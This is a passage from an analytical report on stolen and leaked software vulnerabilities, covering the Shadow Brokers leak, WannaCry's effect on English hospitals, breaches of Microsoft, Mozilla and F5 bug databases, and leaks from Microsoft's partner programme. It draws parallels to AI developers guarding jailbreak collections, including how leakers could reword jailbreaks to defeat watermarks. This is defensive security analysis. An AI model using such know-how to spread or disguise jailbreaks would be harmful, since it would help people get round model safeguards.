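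The NSA did not warn Cisco, Fortinet or the other makers at the time. According to Reuters, it adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, and because it saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, it did not feel obliged to tell the makers immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised this decision in *NSA's Failure to Report Shadow Broker Vulnerabilities Underscores Need for Oversight* (2016). The agency stood to gain by waiting, because it could keep using the tools and might have watched a rival use them too. But its failure to detect anyone else using them for three years turned out to be poor evidence that nobody else had them.

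A forgotten computer could explain the August 2016 sample but explains the later releases less well. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the group had three complete tool kits, which could mean an insider walked out with a portable drive. Other files were unrelated to those kits and seemed to come from different times. They included presentations and other documents that no hacker would need during an operation, and so would be unlikely to leave on a remote machine. Some of the agency's hackers thought skilled outsiders could have broken in.

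None of the leaked files was dated later than 2013, which matches the date of the mistake described to Reuters. Unless the group held back its newest material, this is also some evidence that the thief no longer had access to the NSA's network in 2016. The files may have come from more than one source.

Officials suspected Russia from the beginning, partly because the Shadow Brokers gave tools away instead of quietly selling or using them. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier on Security, 2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that any mole inside the NSA had probably been arrested before the first release, because no country would publish a spy's material while the spy was still in danger. This is a sensible reading of how intelligence services behave, but it assumes that the publisher was one.

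### Harold Martin and Nghia Hoang Pho

Two people who worked for the NSA went to prison for keeping its secrets at home, and the press has linked both to the leak. Harold Martin, a contractor, is the better known. Shortly before the first tools appeared, someone using a Twitter account that investigators believed was Martin's asked for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks". The messages reportedly went to researchers at Kaspersky, which told the US government. The FBI cited the timing of the messages and Martin's access to the same tools to obtain search warrants, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Was a Suspect In Shadow Brokers Leak*.

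Agents searched Martin's home two weeks after the first release and found two decades' worth of classified material in the house, a car and a shed. Prosecutors at first estimated the digital part at 50 terabytes. *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* (Tucker and Kunzelman, 2019) reports that they later cut this estimate sharply. The collection included much of what the Shadow Brokers had.

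There are good reasons to doubt that Martin was behind the releases. They continued while he was in custody. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on, and at his sentencing in July 2019 both sides told the judge there was no evidence he had meant to. According to emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019), his lawyer seemed to accept that the Twitter messages were his but denied they were an offer to sell. The Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* describes a single offence, wilful retention of national defence information.

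Investigators considered whether someone had copied the files from Martin without his knowledge, and none of this rules that out. But his collection ran up to 2016, so a thief who copied it that year would probably have had newer material than anything in the releases.

Pho was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* states that he took top-secret material home from 2010 until March 2015. BuzzFeed News' *An NSA Hacker's Guilty Plea Closes A Chapter In The Kaspersky Saga* identified him as the owner of a home computer from which Kaspersky's antivirus program had collected NSA code. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Russian government hackers stole the tools after the antivirus program detected them.

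Kaspersky gave a different version in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. The company did not name the computer's owner, but placed the computer in the Baltimore area and dated the events to between September and November 2014. Its program flagged NSA tools as malicious and uploaded an archive containing them, as it was designed to. The archive also held source code and four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky said that its chief executive had the archive deleted and that the company found no sign of the data leaving its network. It added that the owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that carried malware, so unknown outsiders probably had access to the computer that October.

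Kaspersky had an interest in clearing itself, because the US government had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but the pirated software is still a plausible route. Under either version, outsiders could have obtained NSA tools by late 2014. Neither version shows that the Shadow Brokers published these files. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* considered it likely that they published some of them. However, the Department of Justice did not mention the group when it announced Pho's sentence, and Krebs on Security (2017) noted that the court papers did not describe what had happened to his files.

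emptywheel's *On the Timing of the Nghia Hoang Pho Plea* (2017) points out that even the two collections together might not account for everything that leaked. The Associated Press reported in July 2019 that the authorities had never publicly linked anyone to the Shadow Brokers (SecurityWeek, *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up*). Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, told the AP that "anything could be true".

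The two people convicted both had access to NSA secrets and kept large amounts of them at home for years, at the same time and apparently without knowing of each other. With so many copies outside the building, the NSA could not easily tell which one the Shadow Brokers' material came from. Prosecutors in Martin's case pointed out that the government often has to treat material taken home as compromised, and to change or abandon programmes, even when nobody can show that an adversary has seen it. A laboratory that found its jailbreak collection on an employee's laptop would also have to decide whether to treat it as compromised.

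By late 2017 the releases had seriously damaged the NSA's own work. Former employees told the New York Times that the agency was still replacing much of its arsenal and starting fewer operations. They also said some projects had closed after a decade because the Shadow Brokers had published the implants those projects relied on. Criminals and other governments could also use the NSA's finished code immediately, unlike the Vault 7 manuals.

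### A group linked to China already had some of the tools

At least one foreign group had some of the leaked tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. The security company Symantec described the group in its 2019 report *Buckeye*. Buckeye, also known as APT3 or Gothic Panda, had been spying on organisations since at least 2009. Symantec does not name the countries behind such groups, but other researchers and the US authorities link this one to China.

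On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that keeps access to a computer open after an attack. An hour later it attacked a school or university in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017. Buckeye installed it with its own attack tool, which exploited two flaws unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 with the MS17-010 update, and two of the NSA exploits in the April release used the same flaw. Symantec found the other and reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019.

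Symantec could not establish how Buckeye had obtained the NSA's tool. It favored the explanation that Buckeye had captured network traffic, perhaps during an NSA attack, and built its own version from that. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Buckeye's variant differed from the leaked one and appeared to support newer versions of Windows. The group also never used the NSA's program for managing its exploits, which a thief with access to the whole store would probably have taken. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had found a poorly secured NSA server or received the tools from an insider.

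If Symantec is right, Buckeye got the tool without any breach of the store. In that case, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, much as criminals later exposed the Coruna kit to Google, and better security at the agency would not have kept the tool from Buckeye.

Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that Buckeye's use of the tool was the first such case the company had seen, and that it was surprising nobody had noticed for two years. The NSA may have known more than Symantec did. But the case makes the agency's reasoning about the Cisco and Fortinet tools look weaker, since a capable group can use a captured tool against a handful of targets without anybody raising the alarm.

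Jailbreaks differ here in a way that helps defenders, because anyone who tries one on a hosted model sends the text to the developer. The developer is therefore the party most likely to capture the jailbreak, and can also fix the model. This advantage doesn't extend to downloaded copies, since the developer never receives the text.

### What WannaCry did to English hospitals

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It infected 34 and locked their devices. The other 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 general practices. An earlier version of the audit office's report put the number of affected trusts at 81.

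The number of cancelled appointments is less certain. NHS England identified 6,912 cancellations between 12 and 18 May, and estimated a total of about 19,500 from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. The total includes operations, but some newspapers wrongly reported that all the cancellations were operations. Nobody collected figures on cancelled appointments with general practitioners, or on how many patients and ambulances had to go elsewhere when five areas diverted emergency cases. NHS Digital believed that no patient data was stolen, and the authorities said that no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

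Two years later Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, tried to measure the attack's effect from routine hospital records. They compared daily activity at infected and non-infected trusts during the week of the attack, using the rest of April to June 2017 as a baseline. They also adjusted for the day of the week, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals. This method is better than adding up reports from hospitals in the middle of a crisis because it can separate the attack's effect from ordinary fluctuation.

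Hospital activity across all trusts was normal that week, but infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions per day than expected. Emergency admissions there fell by 4%, planned admissions by 9%, and accident and emergency attendances by 6%. Infected trusts also cancelled about 50% more outpatient appointments per day than the other trusts, or about 13,500 extra cancellations over the week (95% confidence interval about 9,500 to 17,600).

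That is lower than the official estimate, but NHS England estimated the cancellations caused by the attack at any trust, while Ghafur and colleagues counted only the excess at infected ones. Their comparison group also seems to have included the 46 trusts that were disrupted without being infected, which would make the attack look milder than it was. As a rough check, national records show that hospitals cancelled about 175,600 outpatient appointments in the week of WannaCry, against 164,400 the week before and 163,200 the week after. An excess of between 11,000 and 20,000 cancellations seems reasonable, on top of a very large number of routine ones.

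Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in accident and emergency departments, but they called mortality a crude measure of harm. They estimated the difference at infected trusts as zero deaths per trust per day, plus or minus 0.1. Over a week and roughly 30 trusts, that margin could allow for about 20 extra deaths. The researchers also could not measure complications or outcomes for patients whose treatment was delayed. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were urgent referrals for possible cancer.

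The study valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. The Department of Health and Social Care estimated much higher costs: £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for extra IT support during the attack, and £73 million for restoring data and systems afterwards. To estimate lost output, the department assumed that WannaCry had disrupted 1% of all NHS services, including general practice, whereas Ghafur and colleagues used recorded hospital activity and left out IT costs. The lower figure is better founded for lost hospital care, but by the department's estimate, restoring data and systems may have accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total cost.

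### Global costs and NotPetya

Estimates of the worldwide damage are much weaker. The National Audit Office reported more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* gave more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the cost of WannaCry and NotPetya at "billions of dollars" each, without giving a source or method. The most widely repeated figure for WannaCry alone, $4 billion, is a projection of possible losses that Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, made within days of the outbreak.

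NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and Western governments blamed Russia. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion but published no calculation. Some individual losses are better documented because companies reported them to investors. FedEx, for example, put the cost of the attack on a European subsidiary at $300 million.

The leaked exploits account for only part of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage. NotPetya first reached its victims through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a network, it spread using EternalBlue and another NSA exploit, but also using passwords taken from infected machines, which worked even on fully patched computers. It would have done serious harm without the Shadow Brokers. Attributing the full $10 billion to the leak would therefore overstate the leak's damage, probably by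 a lot, though no published estimate divides the losses between the exploits and the stolen passwords. Attributing WannaCry's damage to the leak is much safer, because WannaCry depended on EternalBlue to spread.

### The dispute over hoarding and the NSA's warning

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. He compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as GeekWire reported, and said that agencies such as the NSA and the CIA should disclose flaws so makers could fix them. Microsoft was not a neutral party, since it had written the faulty code. Smith accepted part of the responsibility on the industry's behalf. He said in WGBH's *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits on Cyberweapons* (2017) that companies had to make patching as easy as possible and that customers then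 had to apply the patches.

The case for the NSA comes largely from unnamed officials who told the Washington Post that EternalBlue was necessary for foreign intelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency used the tool for about five years, and one former official described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". Some NSA staff had nonetheless thought the tool was so powerful that the agency should tell Microsoft about the flaw it exploited.

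The agency also said that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found. This offers limited reassurance, because the NSA kept back the most valuable ones, and the flaws most useful for spying are often those that would do the most harm if they leaked. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the value of the intelligence, but they can see some of the harm caused by waiting. A fix released a few years earlier would have been on many more machines by May 2017, and would have closed the flaw that Buckeye was using in 2016. Whether the US government's internal process for making such decisions took these risks seriously enough is a separate question.

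According to a Washington Post account that Goodin relays in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials eventually told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the Shadow Brokers had the exploit, and this led to the March patch. The same account faults the officials for not telling the public how serious the flaw was.

There was some reason to keep quiet before 14 March, when a public statement would have alerted attackers to a flaw that had no patch. That reason was much weaker once the patch was out, because the thieves already knew what they had. Only the people deciding which of 18 bulletins to deal with first did not know about the stolen exploit. A short public statement that one existed for this flaw would probably have persuaded some of them to patch it quickly, although it might also have prompted the group to publish sooner.

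A public warning from the NSA would not have persuaded everyone to patch. The exploit was public and widely reported from 14 April, which was a stronger warning than any the NSA could have given, and hundreds of thousands of computers were still unpatched four weeks later. English hospitals had also received critical alerts. The private warning to Microsoft almost certainly did more good than a public one would have. Customers of Cisco and Fortinet did not get patches in advance, because the companies had to begin work on them after the exploits were public. By the NSA's reported account, it had known for three years that someone might have those tools.

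## Intruders in software makers' bug databases: Microsoft, Mozilla and F5

Intruders broke into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013. The public learned of the breach from Reuters in October 2017, five months after Microsoft's president had criticised governments for hoarding vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and F5, which makes network equipment, announced similar break-ins themselves. Unlike the NSA and the CIA, all three companies could fix the flaws in their own stores. Each also had to decide when to tell its customers.

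### The 2013 breach at Microsoft

Five former Microsoft employees told Reuters about the breach in separate interviews. According to *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017), the database described critical, unfixed vulnerabilities in some of the world's most widely used software, including Windows. The former employees said it was poorly protected, with little more than a password needed to get in.

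Microsoft discovered the breach in early 2013, after a skilled group had broken into Apple, Facebook, Twitter and other technology companies. Security researchers call the group Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron, and disagree about whether a government backs it. On 22 February 2013 Microsoft published a brief statement confirming a similar intrusion. The company said that the intrusion involved "a small number of computers", including some in its Mac business unit, and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data, but it did not mention the bug database. The statement may have been literally true, since a list of Windows flaws is not customer data, but customers could not have learned from it that they were at risk.

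Microsoft then separated the database from its corporate network and required two forms of authentication to open it. The former employees thought the company had probably fixed the flaws within months. Eric Rosenbach, a senior Pentagon cyber official at the time, said that until then anyone with the information would have had a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers. Neither Rosenbach nor Mark Weatherford, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, had known about the breach.

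Microsoft declined to discuss the incident with Reuters. A spokesperson later told SecurityWeek that the company had found no evidence "of information being stolen and used in subsequent attacks" (*Unpatched Flaws Possibly Stolen From Microsoft in 2013 Hack*). This could mean that the intruders stole nothing, or that they stole information but nobody used it in attacks. One former employee insisted that the intruders had taken bugs. The breach is credible because five people described it separately, but the number of flaws taken has never become public.

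### How Microsoft looked for misuse of the flaws

Microsoft worried that the intruders were using the flaws against other organisations, so it carried out an internal study. It took the date on which each flaw had entered the database and the date of its patch, and compared them with the timing of breaches elsewhere. An attack could fall into one of three periods:

- before the flaw entered the database, in which case the attacker must have learned of it somewhere else;
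- after the patch, when a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from the patch itself;
- between the two dates, which is what theft would look like if the attack also came after the break-in, but which rediscovery could explain as well.

According to Menn, the study found that attackers had used flaws from the database in later attacks, but concluded that the attackers could have got the information elsewhere. That conclusion helped Microsoft justify keeping the breach secret. Two employees said in 2017 that the company stood by the assessment, but three of the five former employees said the study had too little data to be conclusive.

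The three have the better argument. Rediscovery is nearly always possible, so comparing dates was almost bound to lead to the conclusion it did. It would have been more informative to check whether attackers used the flaws in the database more often than similar flaws that Microsoft learned of only after the break-in. A clear excess would have pointed to theft. The former employees did not describe such a comparison, and it might have been inconclusive anyway because few attacks were known.

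The study also missed attacks. Microsoft judged when attacks on a flaw began partly from the automatic reports that computers send when software crashes. Security experts told Reuters that most sophisticated attacks cause no crash, and that the most attractive targets, such as government computers holding sensitive information, are the least likely to send reports. An espionage campaign could therefore leave no trace in the data. As an invented example, suppose the thieves attacked 100 computers, one attack in 20 caused a crash, and one in ten of the computers sent crash reports. The chance of Microsoft receiving no report would be 0.995^100, or about 61%.

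Some misuse would not match any entry in the database, because a person who reads hundreds of bug reports learns which parts of a program are fragile and can look there for flaws that nobody has recorded. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the thieves did not start anything on the scale of WannaCry, which would have produced many crash reports. It provides little evidence about quiet spying, which a group this skilled was more likely to attempt.

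If intruders stole a developer's collection of jailbreaks for a hosted AI model, the developer could run a better study by searching its conversation records for them. The search would miss reworded versions and anything older than the records.

### The Mozilla breach and its access logs

Most of Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla, is open to the public, but only privileged users can read reports of security flaws that are still dangerous. On 4 September 2015 Mozilla announced that an intruder had got into one of these users' accounts. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, which had also been breached.

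Bugzilla's logs showed exactly which entries the intruder had opened and when, so Mozilla could publish much more than Microsoft's former employees were able to tell Reuters. The figures in Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) show that the intruder opened 185 non-public entries. Of these, 110 were confidential for reasons unrelated to software security, 22 described minor security problems and 53 described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe ones in the released version of Firefox when the intruder read about them. The other ten remained open for these periods afterwards:

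| Time from the intruder's access to the fix | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Somebody used one of the seven flaws with shorter windows to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla patched the flaw on 6 August 2015 and said it believed the attacker had used information from Bugzilla. As in Microsoft's case, the attacker could have found the flaw independently. But Mozilla had a log of an intruder opening the report no more than 36 days before the patch, which is much stronger evidence of a link than Microsoft had. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine flaws.

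The flaw that stayed open for 335 days must have been fixed in August 2015, because the earliest confirmed access was in September 2014 and Mozilla had released the last fixes by 27 August 2015. Mozilla discovered the breach that same month and may have hurried the repair once it knew that an outsider had read the report. If it had noticed the intruder in 2014, it could presumably have fixed the flaw much sooner.

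Mozilla was also lucky in its timing. *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016), a Mozilla engineer's account, says that the intruder had searched for one class of flaw. Mozilla's engineers had just spent a year removing the underlying cause of that class instead of repairing each case. Any proof of concept in the bug reports on such flaws would therefore probably have been useless, even against similar flaws that nobody had yet found. Only two of the severe flaws were still open when Mozilla learned of the breach. The engineer was defending a project they had worked on, but the claim that Mozilla had already fixed more than 80% of the severe flaws agrees with the official count of 43 out of 53.

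The harm from a stolen bug list depends heavily on how many of the bugs are still unfixed. At Mozilla, 19% of the severe ones were. An AI developer would know what share of its collected jailbreaks still work only if it regularly retested them against the models in use.

Mozilla reset the passwords of all privileged users and made them use two-factor authentication. It also reduced the number of these users, limited what each could see, and began auditing their activity more closely.

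### F5 and the stolen source code

F5's main product, BIG-IP, directs traffic to an organisation's applications and controls access to them. Its customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500. F5 announced in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 October, that it had learned on 9 August of a state-backed intruder with long-term access to its systems. The intruder had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was working on. Some of the stolen files also contained configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

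The intruders broke into F5 in late 2023, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal (2025), which cited people briefed by the company. They entered through F5 software that staff had left exposed to the internet, against the guidance F5 gives its customers. They then did almost nothing for more than a year, a tactic that one of the people said intruders use against companies that delete their logs after about a year. People familiar with the matter blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and a Chinese official called the claim groundless.

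Missing logs would weaken F5's assurances. The company said it knew of no exploitation of the undisclosed flaws. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) attributes its findings to an "investigation of available logs". If logs from the start of the intrusion were missing, F5 could not have seen everything the intruders did then. The company had better support for its statement that nobody had tampered with its source code, because two outside security firms had reviewed the code.

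F5 released patches on the day of the announcement, as CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-037* (2025) noted. The company said the patches covered the high-severity flaws described in the stolen information. Customers downloaded the new releases 24,000 times in the first week.

F5 had rated one of the flaws fixed that day 7.5 out of 10, believing it could only interrupt service. In March 2026 it raised the score to 9.8, because the flaw could let an attacker run code, and attackers were already using it. The October patch worked, but according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026), F5 had not said when the attacks began, so some could have come before the patch.

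The flaw fits F5's description of the stolen material, but there is no public evidence that the thieves had read about it or carried out the attacks. The case does show that assurances based on severity ratings can be unreliable. In October F5 had said, presumably in good faith, that it knew of no undisclosed flaw of this kind, but an intruder with the source code might have understood the flaw better than F5 did. An AI developer could be misled in the same way if it judged the seriousness of a theft by the Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks.

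It is hard to tell how many customers were still exposed. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reported in April that more than 14,000 systems were vulnerable, citing the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for such machines. But in September, *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) put Shadowserver's count of all installations visible online at just over 15,000. The April figure may therefore include many patched systems.

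The September article concerned a different flaw, which attackers exploited before F5 had a patch. In November F5 fixed six more critical flaws, with no reports of exploitation, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (2026). Neither article links these flaws to the theft. An outside researcher found four of the six, presumably without the stolen code, so a new zero-day in BIG-IP is weak evidence that the thieves are using what they took. F5 could make the stolen list of open flaws useless by fixing them, but the stolen source code will remain useful for as long as BIG-IP contains much of it.

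### Detection, notice and evidence of use

| | Microsoft | Mozilla | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's first access | not public | September 2014, possibly September 2013 | late 2023 |
| Discovery | early 2013 | August 2015 | 9 August 2025 |
| Time undetected | unknown | about 11 months, possibly 23 | about 20 months |
| Public learns of the theft | October 2017, from Reuters | 4 September 2015 | 15 October 2025 |
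| Time from discovery to notice | more than four and a half years | five weeks at most | 67 days |
| Fixes at the time of notice | probably complete since 2013 | complete for eight days | released the same day |
| Evidence of use | attacks used some of the flaws, source disputed | one attack, probably from the stolen data | none known in October 2025; attackers later used one flaw fixed that day |

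Mozilla and F5 each took about a year or more to notice the intruder, much as the CIA took to notice its loss. Three known cases are too few to give a reliable average, and the table necessarily omits companies that never noticed a theft.

At both Mozilla and F5, only about a tenth of the time that customers were unknowingly at risk came between the company discovering the breach and telling them. Most of the argument after such a breach is about this delay. Detecting the breach in half the time would have helped customers more than announcing the theft on the day the company discovered it.

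### Whether to announce before the fixes are out

None of the three companies announced the theft of its flaws before it had fixes for them. The main reason for waiting is that an announcement also reaches the thieves, who then have a reason to use or sell the flaws quickly, before they become worthless and while customers have no patch to install. Other attackers may also start examining the same product, and investigators lose the chance to watch an intruder who thinks nobody has noticed.

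On 12 September, 34 days after F5 learned of the intruder, the US Department of Justice decided that a delay in disclosing the breach was warranted. Securities rules normally give a listed company four business days to report an incident after judging it material, but they allow more time when disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. F5's filing does not give the department's reasons or the date on which F5 judged the breach material. When customers asked why the company had not spoken sooner, its security chief mentioned accuracy and cooperation with law enforcement.

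The case for early notice is that the thieves already have the information and customers can often protect themselves without a patch. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency directive on the day of F5's announcement. FedRAMP passed it on to cloud providers in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), asking them to do three things within a week: install the new patches, make sure the devices' management interfaces were not reachable from the internet, and disconnect devices too old to receive updates. Customers could have done the second and third in August. F5 had long advised them to protect those interfaces, but general advice is easy to put off, as F5's own staff had done.

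The choice depends on how these two effects compare. If early notice lets customers cut their exposure by 30% but provokes the thieves into attacking 50% more often, the harm before the patch would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times the harm under silence, so waiting would be slightly better. If customers could instead halve their exposure, the figure would be 0.75, and early notice would be clearly better. Neither number is available from the three cases. A company could warn its most exposed customers privately, but any of them might leak the warning. A member of Microsoft's partner programme for security firms leaked advance details of a flaw.

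Companies also have selfish reasons to keep breaches quiet. F5's shares fell by more than 10% the day after its announcement. Investors sued in December 2025, and the *F5 Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of concealing the breach while making confident statements about its security. The suit covers share purchases from October 2024 onwards, according to a law firm's press release, Hagens Berman's *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Faces Securities Class Action Amid Cybersecurity Incident* (2025). That period begins more than nine months before F5 says it knew of the intruder, so part of the case may fail even if F5 was wrong to wait once it knew. But a company facing such losses should not be the only judge of whether waiting serves its customers.

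On balance, a company should usually finish the fixes and then announce the breach promptly, but it should also set a deadline for the announcement and keep to it even if the fixes are late. It should announce sooner if someone is already using the flaws or if customers can protect themselves effectively without a patch. Mozilla came close to this. F5's delay is harder to judge without knowing the government's reasons, though some customers would probably have been safer with a warning in August.

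Microsoft's silence is the hardest to defend. Its former employees said the company kept quiet partly because patches were already out in many cases, but patches remove the best reason for secrecy. An announcement later in 2013 would have encouraged customers to install the patches and let government agencies re-examine earlier intrusions. It might also have led other companies to check their own bug databases, including Mozilla, whose database was still accessible to anyone with the right password in September 2014.

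It makes sense for a developer to wait for a fix before announcing the theft of a jailbreak that works only on its own hosted models, since only the developer can repair them and users can do little in the meantime. If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, those companies need a private warning at once. With downloaded models or dangerous-capability results, the problem might never be fixed, so a promise to announce a theft "once the problem is fixed" should include a deadline in days.

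## Leaks by authorised recipients: Microsoft's partner programme

Every month Microsoft gives security companies in its Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) advance details of flaws in its software, in some cases days before customers can install a patch. Microsoft expelled one member for a leak in 2012. It also investigated members after two much larger waves of attacks, in 2021 and 2025, but has not publicly established that any of them was responsible.

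### How the early warning works

When Microsoft (2008) announced the programme, attack code was sometimes appearing within hours of a patch. Antivirus companies had to work out the flaw from the patch at the same time as the attackers. MAPP gives partners a head start, so they can have detection rules ready when the patch comes out. The rules also protect partners' customers who take weeks to install the patch.

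Microsoft says the programme has more than 100 partners. Its current rules require each partner to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers and show that it can keep the data safe. A partner may not sell tools for attacking networks, even for legitimate security testing. Thirty days after each release, it must tell Microsoft which flaws it built protections for and provide data on how those protections performed. These reports should let Microsoft estimate how many attacks the early warning stops. Outsiders would need that figure to weigh the programme's benefits against its leaks.

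Partners receive technical details and occasionally a proof of concept. In 2012 the package also included step-by-step instructions for triggering a flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Until 2025 the programme had three tiers. Microsoft told entry-level partners about flaws 24 hours before the patch, and more established partners five days before. A small invited group that helped to test the guidance could find out up to two weeks before, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

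### The leak of March 2012

In May 2011 Luigi Auriemma, an Italian security researcher, found a flaw in the part of Windows that lets people operate a computer remotely. He sold the finding to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme then run by HP that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. ZDI told Microsoft about the flaw that August.

Microsoft released the patch on 13 March 2012. Threatpost reported that MAPP partners had received the details about 24 hours earlier, and that a proof of concept was on a Chinese download site the day the patch came out. Microsoft learned of the public code on 15 March. The next day, its security director, Yunsun Wee, wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details in the code appeared to match those the company had given its partners.

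On 3 May Microsoft (2012) announced that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. This was the first known breach of MAPP. In the announcement, *MAPP Update*, Microsoft also said it had tightened its controls from the May release onwards, but did not describe the changes. It would not say how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (2012), so it is unclear whether DPTech published the code itself or passed it to somebody who did. Nobody has explained DPTech's motive.

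The leak seems to have done little direct harm. The public code could crash a Windows machine but not take it over, although some news reports described it as a working exploit that gave attackers remote control. Wee knew of no public code that could do that. The patch was also available by the time the code appeared. The worry was that somebody would develop the code into a working remote-control exploit. Other researchers told ITBusiness.ca that the code was unreliable but would be a good starting point, and a website was already offering $1,500 for a version that worked in a popular attack-testing toolkit.

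### Identifying a leaker by unique data

Auriemma recognised the leaked code because it contained data from the original report to ZDI. He had altered that data by hand, so someone who rediscovered the flaw, or worked it out from the patch, was unlikely to have produced exactly the same data. This ruled out independent discovery, the explanation that made Microsoft's own 2013 study of its stolen bug database inconclusive.

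The unique data showed where the code had started but not where it had leaked, because ZDI and Microsoft had both held the data for months. Suspicion first fell on ZDI. However, Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* reported that the program built around the data dated from November 2011 and carried labels referring to Microsoft's security response centre. Someone at Microsoft had apparently written it for internal tests three months after ZDI handed over the report, so the leak must have happened at Microsoft or at a later recipient.

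Auriemma thought a MAPP partner was the most likely source of the leak, a Microsoft employee a possible one and an outside hacker the least likely. Threatpost reported that the code included information available only to partners, which supported the partner theory. But if every partner had received the same file, its contents could not show which one had leaked it. Microsoft must have had further evidence against DPTech, such as a difference between partners' copies, access records or an admission.

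A company can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, which is called watermarking. If a file has seven places where either of two harmless variants will do, there are 2^7 = 128 distinct versions, enough for every MAPP partner to have its own. Microsoft had used watermarks in partner material before 2021, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, though it is unknown whether one exposed DPTech.

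A watermark may not identify the leaker even when the owner recovers the leaked file. Two recipients can compare their copies to see where they differ, and anyone who rewrites the code may remove the marks. A surviving mark shows only whose copy leaked, and an intruder may have stolen that copy from an honest partner.

Jailbreaks would be harder to watermark. Small changes of wording might stop a jailbreak from working, so the developer would have to test each version. A leaker could also reword the text in minutes to remove the watermark. Watermarks would probably catch a recipient who was careless or did not know about them, but they would do less against an intelligence service.

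### The Exchange attacks of 2021

The second suspected leak involved flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that organisations use to run their own email servers. A timeline compiled by Krebs on Security (2021) shows that a leak from partners can explain only part of the attacks. The security company Volexity later found attack traffic going back to 3 January. Orange Tsai, a researcher at the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE, reported the flaws to Microsoft on 5 January. Microsoft shared the details with its top tier of partners around 18 February, according to TechCentral. The first attacks therefore began more than six weeks before Microsoft told any partner about the flaws.

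The suspicion concerns a second wave of attacks on 26 and 27 February, when attackers moved from selected targets to scanning the whole internet and breaking into any vulnerable server they found. Microsoft brought its patch forward by a week, to 2 March, but the attacks compromised more than 60,000 email systems. People familiar with the investigation told the Wall Street Journal that the tools used in the second wave resembled a proof of concept that Microsoft had sent to some partners a few days earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange*.

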